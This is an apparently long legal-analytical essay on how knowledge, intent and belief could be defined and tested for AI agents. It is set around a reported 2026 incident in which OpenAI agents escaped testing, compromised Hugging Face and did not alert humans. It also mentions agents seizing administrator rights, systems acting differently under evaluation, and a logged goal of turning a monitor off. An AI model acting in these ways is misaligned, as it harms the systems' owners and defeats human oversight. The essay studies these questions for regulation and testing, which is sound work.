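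The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors bringing charges under the Act must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised "at the time of the defendant's conduct". The policy therefore specifies both whose awareness matters and when.

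Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce something that read "like a criminal indictment". Johnson gives the companies' probable reply, that no human directed the agents to hack anyone or even suggested it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not look to the current Act for a charge. Ohm's substitution shows that the agents' conduct was serious. But an employee is a person who can commit a crime for which the employer may have to answer, so making the substitution assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

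Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it, but that no company can say so after a second, third or fourth incident. According to Stanciuc, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times.

Whether repeated testing proves knowledge depends on what the defendant has to know. OpenAI's managers certainly know by now that agents can break out of a test, but that is different from knowing that the agents in today's test are inside a particular company's servers. Suppose each round of testing carries a 2 per cent chance of a break-out. Someone who knows this and starts one round may be reckless. Over 300 rounds, at least one break-out is practically certain, since 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ is about 0.998. Repetition is good evidence of recklessness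 in each round, but it proves knowledge only if a court judges the whole testing programme as one act. Justice Sotomayor's distinction between general and specific knowledge in *Cox* is a reason for a court to hesitate to do so.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the lawsuit described in Bot Mutiny under state law in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. California's computer-crime statute applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone else's access. To meet the objection that the agents did the hacking, LASST relies on a provision in force since January, which bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) cites the provision as a sign that the people and companies behind an agent are generally accountable for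 it. However, the provision only removes a defence. LASST must still prove either that OpenAI's staff had the required knowledge or that the agents had it and their knowledge counts as the company's.

As evidence of what the staff knew, LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and that agents got into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no trial has taken place. The court may never reach the question of knowledge, because LASST must first show that it was itself injured. The injury it claims is that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the incident. LASST wants an injunction, not damages, and its proposed order would forbid OpenAI to access systems "knowingly", whether directly or through its agents. If a judge granted the order in those words, the parties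 could argue again after another incident about whose knowledge counts.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided much of this difficulty in the state's own suit on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he alleges OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. This allegation concerns what people knew when they made their own decisions, before and between the incidents, so nobody has to establish what an agent believed in July. OpenAI answers that the state has singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. That answer may help against a charge of unusual carelessness, but it makes it harder for the company to say that it did not foresee the danger.

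On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act that would amend the federal hacking law. Accounts differ on the mental state it would require. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that, just before the announcement, Hawley described the bill as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the announced bill, says a developer would be liable, criminally as well as civilly, if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it would reach further than Hawley's "reckless design".

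葉 writes that operators are liable if they know that their agent will "recklessly" cause damage by hacking. Read literally, this requires the operator to know that the agent will be reckless, so a court would have to decide whether software can disregard a risk. Hawley instead describes the recklessness as the user's, which would require quite different evidence.

Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no mental element, where an AI agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

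### Finding a state of mind in a company

Courts faced a similar problem with companies long before AI. A company is a legal person, but it knows things only through the people who work for it. Courts have developed three main ways of deciding which of those people's mental states count, and a drafter can try applying each to an AI system made of several models, tools and a memory.

Suppose a shop's customer-service system has a recall database that lists heaters with serial numbers beginning K4 as a fire risk, and a memory file showing that one customer owns a K4 heater. She asks whether she can leave it on overnight. The main model, which chooses what to look up and writes the reply, opens neither record and tells her that she can. Did the system tell her something it knew to be false?

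**Senior officers.** English courts traditionally identified a company with the few people who direct it. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco advertised cheap washing powder but charged a customer the full price, because an assistant had put out ordinary packets and the branch manager had not checked. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and another person was at fault. The House of Lords held that the branch manager was not part of the company's directing mind, so he counted as another person and Tesco was not guilty.

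This approach works badly for large organisations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not show the necessary fault in any one senior person, and the judges would not add together the failings of several. Parliament has since widened the class of people whose mental state counts as the company's for economic crimes to include senior managers. It has also created some offences of failing to prevent a crime, which do not require proof that a director knew of it.

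In the heater case, the main model is the closest thing to a senior officer. It had seen neither record, so its reply was an honest mistake. A target written this way is easy to check because a tester only has to examine one component. But a developer could satisfy it with a main model that delegates nearly everything and receives little information back. Training might produce the same design unintentionally if models that learn awkward facts break the rule more often and so score worse.

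Since a 1909 case about a railway that gave illegal rebates to sugar shippers, American federal courts have held companies responsible for crimes that any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares this with the position of Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could trade with a fund that their master had given them. A master who had ordered a transaction was fully liable for it; otherwise he was liable only up to the value of the fund.

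Under an any-employee rule, an AI system knowingly does something forbidden if one of its components both has the knowledge and does the act. The shop's system still did not act knowingly, because no component had connected the recall with the serial number. An agent that called its plan hacking and then carried it out would have acted knowingly. If one agent recognised the hacking and said so but did nothing, while another acted without having seen that remark, neither alone would meet the test. Liu reports testimony that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face. To apply the rule, an investigator would need to establish which agents had read which messages before they acted.

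Whether a court could attribute those agents' knowledge to OpenAI is a separate question. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the LASST suit holds OpenAI "responsible for the conduct of its agents". Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks a system for a report on market trends. The system sends out subordinate agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Current law treats the agents as property, so nobody can sue them, and such a general request hardly shows that the user knew what would follow.

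One proposal is to use the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. How far it pursues goals stands in for intent, what it predicts stands in for foresight, and its safety features stand in for the standard of care. This avoids treating software as a person. But a claimant would still have to connect a feature to someone's choice, since a system can predict a harm that no one at the company has noticed.

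**Collective knowledge.** *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case for adding employees' knowledge together. American banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer in Boston withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew in the course of their work, so if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, and the federal appeals court upheld the instruction. The court reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape liability by pleading ignorance of information divided in this way.

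Critics object that combining employees' knowledge can attribute to a company a mental state that no employee had. If a clerk in one office knows that a customer withdrew $12,000, and a lawyer in another knows that such withdrawals must be reported, neither has knowingly failed to report anything. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of this objection in 2010, in the case of a contractor accused of knowingly making false claims for government money. It rejected an instruction that let jurors combine what different employees knew, because they could then find the company liable even if no individual knew that a claim was false. In the Boston case, the appeals judges also saw evidence, beyond the employees' combined knowledge, that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duty, and some scholars read the decision as one about wilful blindness.

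It seems wrong to add the two records together and conclude that the shop's system knew the heater was dangerous and lied about it, because neither record influenced the reply. If a tester changed the serial number in the customer's file to a safe one, the reply would stay the same.

But suppose the shop adds a filter it has trained to keep complaints down. One component marks whether a product is under recall, another marks whether the customer owns it, and the filter deletes safety warnings only when both are true. The filter uses these two yes-or-no signals and has no information about heaters or fires. No component holds the belief that the customer is in danger, yet the system withholds the warning from exactly the customers who are. If a tester changes the recall record or the ownership record, the warning comes back.

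In that design, it is fair to say that the system knew, for the purposes of a target, even though no component did. (Whether this state counts as a "belief" depends on the drafter's definition.) The fragments count together because the system's conduct depends on their combination. A drafter can therefore accept collective knowledge, provided an intervention test shows this dependence. If the test doesn't show it, the failure is one of design, and a rule with no mental element can address it directly. Such a rule could require the model to check the recall database before it answers any question about a product's safety.

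### Act and state at the same time

Criminal law also requires the conduct element and the mental element to coincide. A man who plans to shoot his neighbour on Saturday, but accidentally runs him over and kills him on Friday, has not murdered him. He wanted the death and caused it, but he was not trying to bring it about when he drove.

Courts have stretched this rule in several ways. In *Thabo Meli* (1954), four men struck their victim on the head as part of a plan to kill him, then rolled him over a low cliff to make his death look like an accident. He was still alive, and died of exposure. The men thought they were disposing of a corpse when they did the act that killed him, but the judges treated the whole plan as one series of acts and upheld the murder convictions.

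In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. He had started the fire by accident, but the House of Lords held that he had a duty to do something about it once he realised what he had done. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a New York case, a driver had a seizure and killed four children. He was not in control of the car when it hit them, but the court held that he could be guilty because he had earlier decided to drive, knowing that he was prone to seizures.

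All three cases have counterparts in agents that work for hours or days. An agent may learn at step 10 that a payment is unauthorised and have another agent send it at step 40. The second agent may believe the payment is authorised. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, a human could not escape guilt by using an unknowing helper in this way. Someone who gives a nurse poisoned medicine for a patient, without telling the nurse, is guilty of the poisoning. This differs from combining fragments of a mental state held by different actors, because one actor has the entire mental element and another only does the act.

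### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

In some cases nobody is thinking about the transaction when it happens. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017, a fault cut the exchange's pricing software off from outside market data. The exchange ran short of orders, and its software began closing out two other customers' positions at whatever price was available. B2C2's program, which was set to use a fallback price when it had too little data, sold those customers about 309 ether at roughly 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

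Quoine's main defence was mistake. A contract may be void if one side was fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other side knew it. No human at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the trial judge looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the relevant part of the program. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal agreed by four to one that the programmer's state of mind was the relevant one, but considered it up to the moment of the trades. The court asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and had meant to profit from that. The defence failed because he had set the price mainly to protect his firm and had no such plan.

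Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. Under this test, the outcome doesn't depend on what one person foresaw months earlier.

The majority relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. The trial judge left open how to treat an AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Determinism is not quite the right dividing line, because a language model with its random sampling switched off also gives much the same output each time, even though nobody chose that output. B2C2's programmer chose the figure of 10 bitcoin, so his reasons could explain the trade. The developer of a trained model chose data, a scoring method and a stopping point, and may be as surprised as anyone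 by what the model does with an unusual order book.

*Quoine* still applies fairly well to the parts of an AI system that people write by hand, such as a standing instruction to quote a certain price when data is missing. For the trained part, applying *Quoine* means looking at what the developer knew from test results and earlier incidents about how the model tends to behave. That knowledge matters for judging the developer, but it cannot establish whether the model lied to a particular customer.

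### Weights, a run or the deployed system

When a drafter writes "the model must not knowingly do X", "the model" could mean the weights, a run or the deployed system. The weights are the numbers set by training. A run is one episode in which a system uses those weights to carry out a task. The deployed system includes the weights and the instructions, tools, filters and memory around them.

A state like "knew that this payment was unauthorised" is hard to attribute to a model's weights alone, because the same weights may be handling thousands of conversations at once, and in one of them the model may be voicing a swindler in a play. Weights have tendencies, so a target about them has to cover many situations. One such target is that the model will pursue access ruled out by its instructions in fewer than one run in 100,000. This is the right kind of target for deciding whether to release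 or retrain a model. Assessing a model this way resembles judging a person's character, which criminal courts mostly avoid when they decide guilt.

A single run comes closest to what a court examines, because it contains a particular act at a particular moment, and a tester can check what information was active when the model chose. But a target for single runs can miss a failure that spans more than one. If a payments agent learns on Tuesday that a supplier is fraudulent and saves a note, and on Wednesday a new run pays the supplier without opening the note, the agent did not know about the fraud during Wednesday's run. Only a target for the deployed system covers this failure, and it should require the agent to read the note rather than claim that the system knew about the fraud.

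For unauthorised access, a target could name its holders and moments like this:

- No agent may enter a computer system while it is aware that it lacks permission.
- An agent that hands a step to another agent is judged by what it knew when it did so.
- An agent that realises it has already entered without permission must stop and tell a human.

The last line follows *Miller* and applies to an agent that got in by honest mistake. It would also have applied at Hugging Face. LASST, citing an independent report on the incident, alleges that the agents "did not attempt to notify humans". A tester could check the agents' messages for that breach, once there was evidence that an agent had realised where it was. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July would need a separate rule, covering the people who made it and what they knew that day.

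## Defining intent, knowledge and belief so that a machine can be tested for them

A tester cannot apply the rule "No agent may enter a computer system while it is aware that it lacks permission" until someone has defined awareness. English judges have mostly managed without such definitions. In *Moloney*, Lord Bridge told trial judges that they should normally "avoid any elaboration or paraphrase" of the word "intent" and trust the jury's good sense. As Ashton notes, the Law Commission considered a statutory definition in 2015 and concluded that the law on offences against the person did not need one.

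Jurors can judge intention without a formal definition because they already use the word in much the same way and know roughly what another person would foresee. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, point out that people cannot assume this common understanding when they judge software. An automated test cannot rely on common sense either, so someone has to specify which measurements count. Researchers have not agreed on how to do this. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, notes that a leading textbook called the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell".

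### A definition built from case law

Ashton drew his definitions from English and American law. Under the main one, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions when it acts:

- Free agency: the agent could have acted differently.
- Knowledge: the agent is able to observe or infer the result.
- Foreseeable causality: by the agent's own estimate, the action can cause the result.
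- Aim: either the agent aims at the result or desires it (explicit aim), or it had another option that it foresaw was less likely to cause the result (implicit aim).

As in the law of attempts, an agent can intend a result that never occurs or is not even possible. Under Ashton's separate definition for means, an agent also directly intends any result that its action causes and that is necessary for something else it intends. An agent obliquely intends a side effect when it intends some result and regards the side effect as almost certain to follow, either from the action alone or from the action and the intended result together. Under these definitions, the cost-cutting agent directly intended to shut down the server and obliquely intended to cut off the clinic's booking line.

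The implicit-aim clause upsets this arrangement. Leaving the server on would have been less likely to cut off the clinic, so under that clause the agent directly intended to cut it off. The man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money also directly intends the deaths, because he could have chosen not to bomb it. This leaves almost no cases for oblique intent to cover. The clause also sets no minimum probability for the result. A quarry foreman who fires a charge without posting a lookout knows he has a safer option, so he would count as aiming at the death of anyone the blast kills, although lawyers would call him reckless. Ashton recognises part of this problem when he remarks that a self-driving car that had to minimise bad outcomes might never leave the garage.

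He defends the implicit-aim clause as a description of what courts do. If a sane person picks up a gun he knows is loaded, points it at someone's head and fires, nobody will believe that he did not aim to harm. But in that case the court infers the aim from the choice, and a drafter who makes the choice part of the definition repeats the mistake of *DPP v Smith*. Ashton and Franklin left implicit aim out when they restated the definition. In their version, an agent intends a result if the result is its goal, it could have refrained, and its action foreseeably caused the result.

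That version is better, but a tester now needs a way to recognise a goal. Ashton and Franklin argue that model-free agents, which learn which actions work without forecasting their results, can still have intentions, much as a person can brake on purpose without deliberating. They borrow a test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who wrote that an agent intends those effects whose absence would make the action a failure in the agent's own eyes. The owner would still consider his plan a success if every passenger on the bombed aircraft survived, but not if the insurer refused to pay.

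Many model-free agents keep a running estimate of the reward still to come, and Ashton and Franklin suggest using it to look for disappointment. A tester could block a result and see whether the estimate falls. But the estimate would also fall at any other sign that less reward was coming, so the tester would have to block the result without disturbing anything else the agent has learned to associate with reward.

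### Intent as the reason for a choice

Another approach bases intent on why the agent preferred one option to another. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done instead, they assume it maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

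Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, assigns numbers to the aircraft bomber's options. The owner values the insurance money at 100 and an afternoon's shopping, his only alternative, at 1. He counts the passengers' deaths as a loss of, say, 10, so bombing the plane is worth 90 to him. If he were certain to get the money either way, shopping would be worth 101 and he would choose it over the bombing, so the money was his reason for bombing the plane. If the passengers were certain to die either way, shopping would be worth −9 and bombing still 90. He would still plant the bomb, so their deaths were not his reason.

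This agrees with the owner's story that he never meant to kill anyone, so the deaths have to come under oblique intent. Under Ashton's formula, the owner obliquely intends the deaths if their probability is above an adjustable threshold, C, given either that he plants the bomb or that he plants it and gets his money. The second condition covers a bomb that will probably fail. The formula also counts trivial side effects as obliquely intended, such as the owner's missed shopping trip, so a target that uses the formula has to list the results it forbids.

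*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refined the idea into the most careful definition of purpose for AI systems so far. On its account, an agent intended an outcome if some alternative to what it did would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow without her.

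In the formal version, π is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and π′ is a policy that it could have followed instead. The main condition is an inequality:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcomes Y fixed in the settings W]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does, π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative, π′, if the outcomes Y were the same as under π, but only in the settings listed in W. A setting is one way that everything outside the agent's control might turn out. If the right side is at least as large as the left, then securing those outcomes in those settings is enough to explain why the agent chose π over π′.

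A minimality condition excludes irrelevant outcomes by requiring that the inequality no longer hold if anything is removed from Y or W. Ward and colleagues give the example of a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and who would have kept the money if she had got only one of these benefits. The condition keeps all three benefits but excludes the charity newsletter that her donation also signs her up for, because she would make the same choice without it.

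### A recommender with two kinds of user

Ward and colleagues' main example is a video recommender that earns 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. Half of users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. They watch only what they prefer, except that everyone watches addictive content. A recommender that always shows addictive content therefore earns 1, while one that always shows comedy earns 0.5 on average. Suppose also that addictive content makes users lose sleep, and that the recommender showing it predicts this with certainty but earns no reward for it.

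| Outcome guaranteed | Expected utility of addictive content | Expected utility of always showing comedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Users who prefer drama watch | 1 | 1 |
| Users lose sleep | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both of these | 1 | 1 |

If the drama lovers were certain to watch, comedy would do as well as addictive content: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The recommender therefore intended them to watch. When comedy is the alternative, the recommender did not intend the comedy lovers to watch, because they would have watched the comedy anyway. If only the lost sleep were guaranteed, comedy would still score 0.5, so the lost sleep does not explain the choice. Guaranteeing both the drama lovers' watching and the lost sleep satisfies the inequality, but so does guaranteeing the watching alone, so the minimality condition excludes the lost sleep. The recommender knew that its users would lose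 sleep but did not intend it.

That finding reverses if tired users will watch anything, because lost sleep then becomes a way of keeping the drama lovers. Guaranteeing lost sleep raises comedy's score to 1, so the recommender intends it as a means. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. In the original example, no such path runs through lost sleep, so a tester with a reliable causal diagram could have ruled out that intent without calculating anything.

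The result also depends on which alternatives the tester considers. Ward and colleagues' recommender can infer users' tastes from their past behaviour, so it could have shown each user what they prefer and earned 1 honestly. Compared with that policy, it intended nothing by showing addictive content, because the two policies were already equally good and no outcome explains the choice between them. The definition requires only one suitable alternative from a reference set, so whoever writes the target has to specify what the set contains. For an agent working in a company, the set should obviously include doing nothing and asking a human.

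Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intent goes wrong when the best outcome depends on luck. They first define what it means to intend to influence something. A robot surgeon operating on a dying patient intends to influence whether the patient lives, but a tester also wants to know which result it was aiming for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require an intended outcome to be the best of those possible. Suppose that some viewers fall asleep at random with the app running, which is worth 3 to the recommender, while ordinary viewing is worth 1. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends only the sleepers' viewing, which it cannot influence, and not the ordinary viewing that it chose its content to get. Ward and colleagues drop the requirement that the outcome be the best one, and prove that under their definition an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes,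 according to its own model of the world. The recommender therefore does not intend the sleepers' viewing, because they would have stayed on the app under any policy.

### From an agent's reasons to its behaviour

To apply the inequality directly, a tester must know the agent's own causal model and its utilities, and nobody reliably knows either for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural definition. The tester fixes one or more outcomes in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the set of fixed outcomes is minimal, the agent behaviourally intended those outcomes.

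They prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree for an agent that responds to every possible intervention with the best available policy. The main step is that fixing an outcome at the value it would have had anyway does not change how well the agent's original policy performs. An optimal agent never switches to a worse policy, so if it still switches, the alternative must now be at least as good as the original, which is the inequality the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if fixing the outcome makes the alternative better than the original, an optimal agent will switch to it.

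To handle ties, the test must also assume that the agent keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better. A real system might not behave this way. With the drama lovers guaranteed, addictive content and comedy both earn 1, and the recommender might keep showing addictive content because switching would earn no more. The test would then miss a real intention. A tester can avoid this by subtracting a small amount, say 0.01, from the reward for addictive content. Addictive content then earns 0.99, which is more than the 0.5 comedy earns without the guarantee but less than the 1 it earns with it.

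No existing system is optimal under every intervention, so the test can err in both directions. An agent that acted for the sake of an outcome may carry on after the tester guarantees it, because the agent did not notice the guarantee, did not believe it, or never learned to do anything else. An agent may also change course for a reason unrelated to the outcome. A developer should therefore keep the subjective definition in the target and treat a change in behaviour as evidence that the definition is met.

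In an early trial of the test for intent, Ward and colleagues reinterpreted results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. An agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Even in this simple game, it was not feasible to check every possible combination of outcomes for minimality.

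They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it gave the first answer to get him to seek help. In another trial, GPT-4 had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said "banana", but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

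In the last trial, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives, since its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues think this may be wrong. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it was like a man who runs over a stranger without realising that the stranger is the uncle he plans to murder. They also allow that GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start, and that the explicit mention of C-4 made avoiding harm outweigh helping the user. In that case the teaching may have been intentional.

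The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named an explosive. A tester could separate the two with a control, such as a sentence that identifies the text as being about C-4 without stating that the user knows how to make it. If the model still refuses, naming the explosive was enough to cause the change. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a more general form of the problem. Researchers could train a language model to be more honest in several ways, and they have no shared intuition about whether these count as the same intervention. Guarantees in a prompt have the same weakness. "An ambulance is on the way" and "My wife has just rung the hospital" might count as one guarantee or two, and a finding that holds for only one of the wordings should not be given much weight.

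Later work has used the definition more than it has tested it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts it to separate deception from accidental misleading, but assesses intent "at the design level", so an outcome is intentional if the designer built the algorithm as it is in order to cause that outcome. Mukherjee and Chang likewise treat a reward function designed to get around copyright protection as direct evidence of specific intent to infringe, and a broad instruction to maximise engagement at all costs as a sign of recklessness or negligence. These readings are good evidence about the designers but unreliable evidence about the system, because a system can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

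### What counts as a machine's belief

All of these definitions depend on what the agent foresees or takes to be true, and so does any rule against knowing wrongdoing. Asking the model what it believes is not enough to test a rule against lying, because the model could lie in its answer. Developers can also use probes to look for beliefs in the model's internal activity. These probes make errors, and even a perfect probe would not settle whether what it detects is a belief.

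In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation mostly matches the truth on subjects the model can be expected to know about, though individual beliefs can still be false. A representation that was wrong half the time about capital cities would be a poor candidate for what the model believes about geography. Accuracy is not sufficient, however, because a probe trained on true and false sentences might reach high accuracy by detecting whether a sentence sounds like an encyclopaedia.

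Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If a payments agent's activity yields a probability of 0.9 for "this payment is authorised" and 0.6 for "this payment is not authorised", the two cannot both be its degrees of belief, because they add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. A developer who needs one probe for geography, another for payroll and a third for sentences containing "not" has probably found three shortcuts rather than a single representation of truth.

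A representation meets the standard of use only if the model draws on it when producing its output. A classifier can extract information from a network that the network never uses, so experimenters usually check for use by altering the representation and seeing whether the model's output changes.

This check is hard to carry out. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) applies the same method to what a model represents about its user's wishes, rather than to its beliefs about facts in general. When a message called for recognition, the model tended to offer feedback instead, although a probe could read the sender's wish from the model's internal activity. The experimenters tried to make the model act on the wish by adding a matching pattern to that activity while it wrote. In one version, the pattern was the difference between the model's average activity on messages that called for recognition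 and on those that did not. Adding it at layer 24, where the probe worked best, did not improve the replies, and strengthening it tended to make them worse. In another version, the experimenters used the probe's weights as the pattern and added it at layer 30. Over a set of 60 messages, the replies then moved steadily towards what the sender wanted as the pattern was strengthened.

A failed attempt to steer a model is weak evidence that the model does not use a given representation, since the experimenter may have picked the wrong pattern or layer. A successful attempt shows that the representation can drive the output when someone amplifies it, but the model may not have been using it before.

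A drafter who borrows the standard of use should be careful about which behaviour has to depend on the belief. Suppose the cost-cutting agent is certain that the clinic's booking line runs on the server and does not care. A tester who removed that belief would see no change, because the agent would switch the server off either way. If the target required the belief to have influenced the act, complete indifference would be a defence. The law has no such requirement, and a thief who knows that an umbrella is someone else's need not be moved by the fact. The tester should look for use in other tasks, for example by asking the same agent to list everyone the shutdown will affect. (The shop's scattered heater records were a different case. There, dependence was the only sign that the records formed a single state at all.)

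Standards for belief don't provide a record of what a model believed at a given moment. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should aim for one. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the clinic uses this server", and believing it, wanting it to be true and suspecting it are different attitudes to it. A central challenge Chalmers proposes is "thought logging", which means building systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

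Many current tools detect only concepts. If a detector for "clinic" is active while the agent works, the agent may believe that the clinic uses the server, believe that it doesn't, or have only read the word in a file name. A log would also have to identify the attitude, such as whether the agent believes something or has it as a goal. The entry "The monitor is off" is harmless if the agent merely believes it, but serious evidence if it is the agent's goal. Enforcing a rule against purpose would therefore require a log of goals, while enforcing one against knowledge would require a log of beliefs and their strengths.

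A drafter can then specify, for a target, that an agent knows a fact when the proposition is true, the agent has a belief-like representation of it, and the agent's confidence is above a stated level, such as 95 per cent. For results, the confidence is the agent's forecast that the result will occur. Under *Woollin* that forecast has to be close to certainty, and the drafter should calculate it on the assumption that the plan works. The definition also has to say whether stored knowledge counts. A model's weights may hold the fact that a supplier went bankrupt, so that the model would answer correctly if asked, even though that fact is not active during the run in which it pays the supplier's invoice. Because criminal liability depends on the defendant's mental state at the time of the act, the closer analogy is to count only what was active during the run, and to deal with facts that were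 stored but inactive through a duty to check.

### Whether the words apply to models at all

Some writers think this effort is misdirected because models have no mental states to find. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) ask whether a chatbot can make law. Many legal theorists hold that a text is law only if someone intended to make it so. Rabanos and Spaić had GPT-4 draft a plausible statute against carrying guns in public, and they conclude that it had no intention in doing so. In their view, output that looks like reasoning is no sign of an inner life, and a model's statements about itself, including ChatGPT's remark that it has no intentions, are poor evidence of how it works. They still call such models agents because the models can act with some independence.

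Rabanos and Spaić's argument is persuasive if an intention has to be part of an inner life, but none of the definitions above requires that. They themselves distinguish the intention to produce a certain kind of text from the intention to make people behave in a certain way, and only the second resembles what Ward and colleagues test for. Rabanos and Spaić's example also gives a tester little evidence, since it is a single reply from February 2024 to a user who had asked for exactly that text.

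Gervais and Nay, who treat legal intent as a tool for assigning consequences, studied longer tasks by asking an AI agent to build a small web server with password protection. They sabotaged the work with missing software, file-permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. Oddly, it finished most often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once, apparently because small fixes could not work and it had to start again with a new design.

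Gervais and Nay compare inferring an AI agent's goal from its persistence with the way courts infer purpose from a person who keeps adapting to obstacles. The comparison is fair for the assigned goal, but a target usually forbids something else the agent might do while pursuing it. If an agent got past a permission error by giving itself administrator rights, its persistence would not show whether it wanted those rights only to get the server working or also for later use. To find out, a tester would have to offer it a working server without the rights and see whether it still took them.

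*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a general measure called the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), commitment over time, and coherence between means and ends. The average places the system on one of five levels, and systems on higher levels get closer supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari would put an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight at roughly 3.0, where Level 3 begins. They say nobody has yet validated the test, and warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

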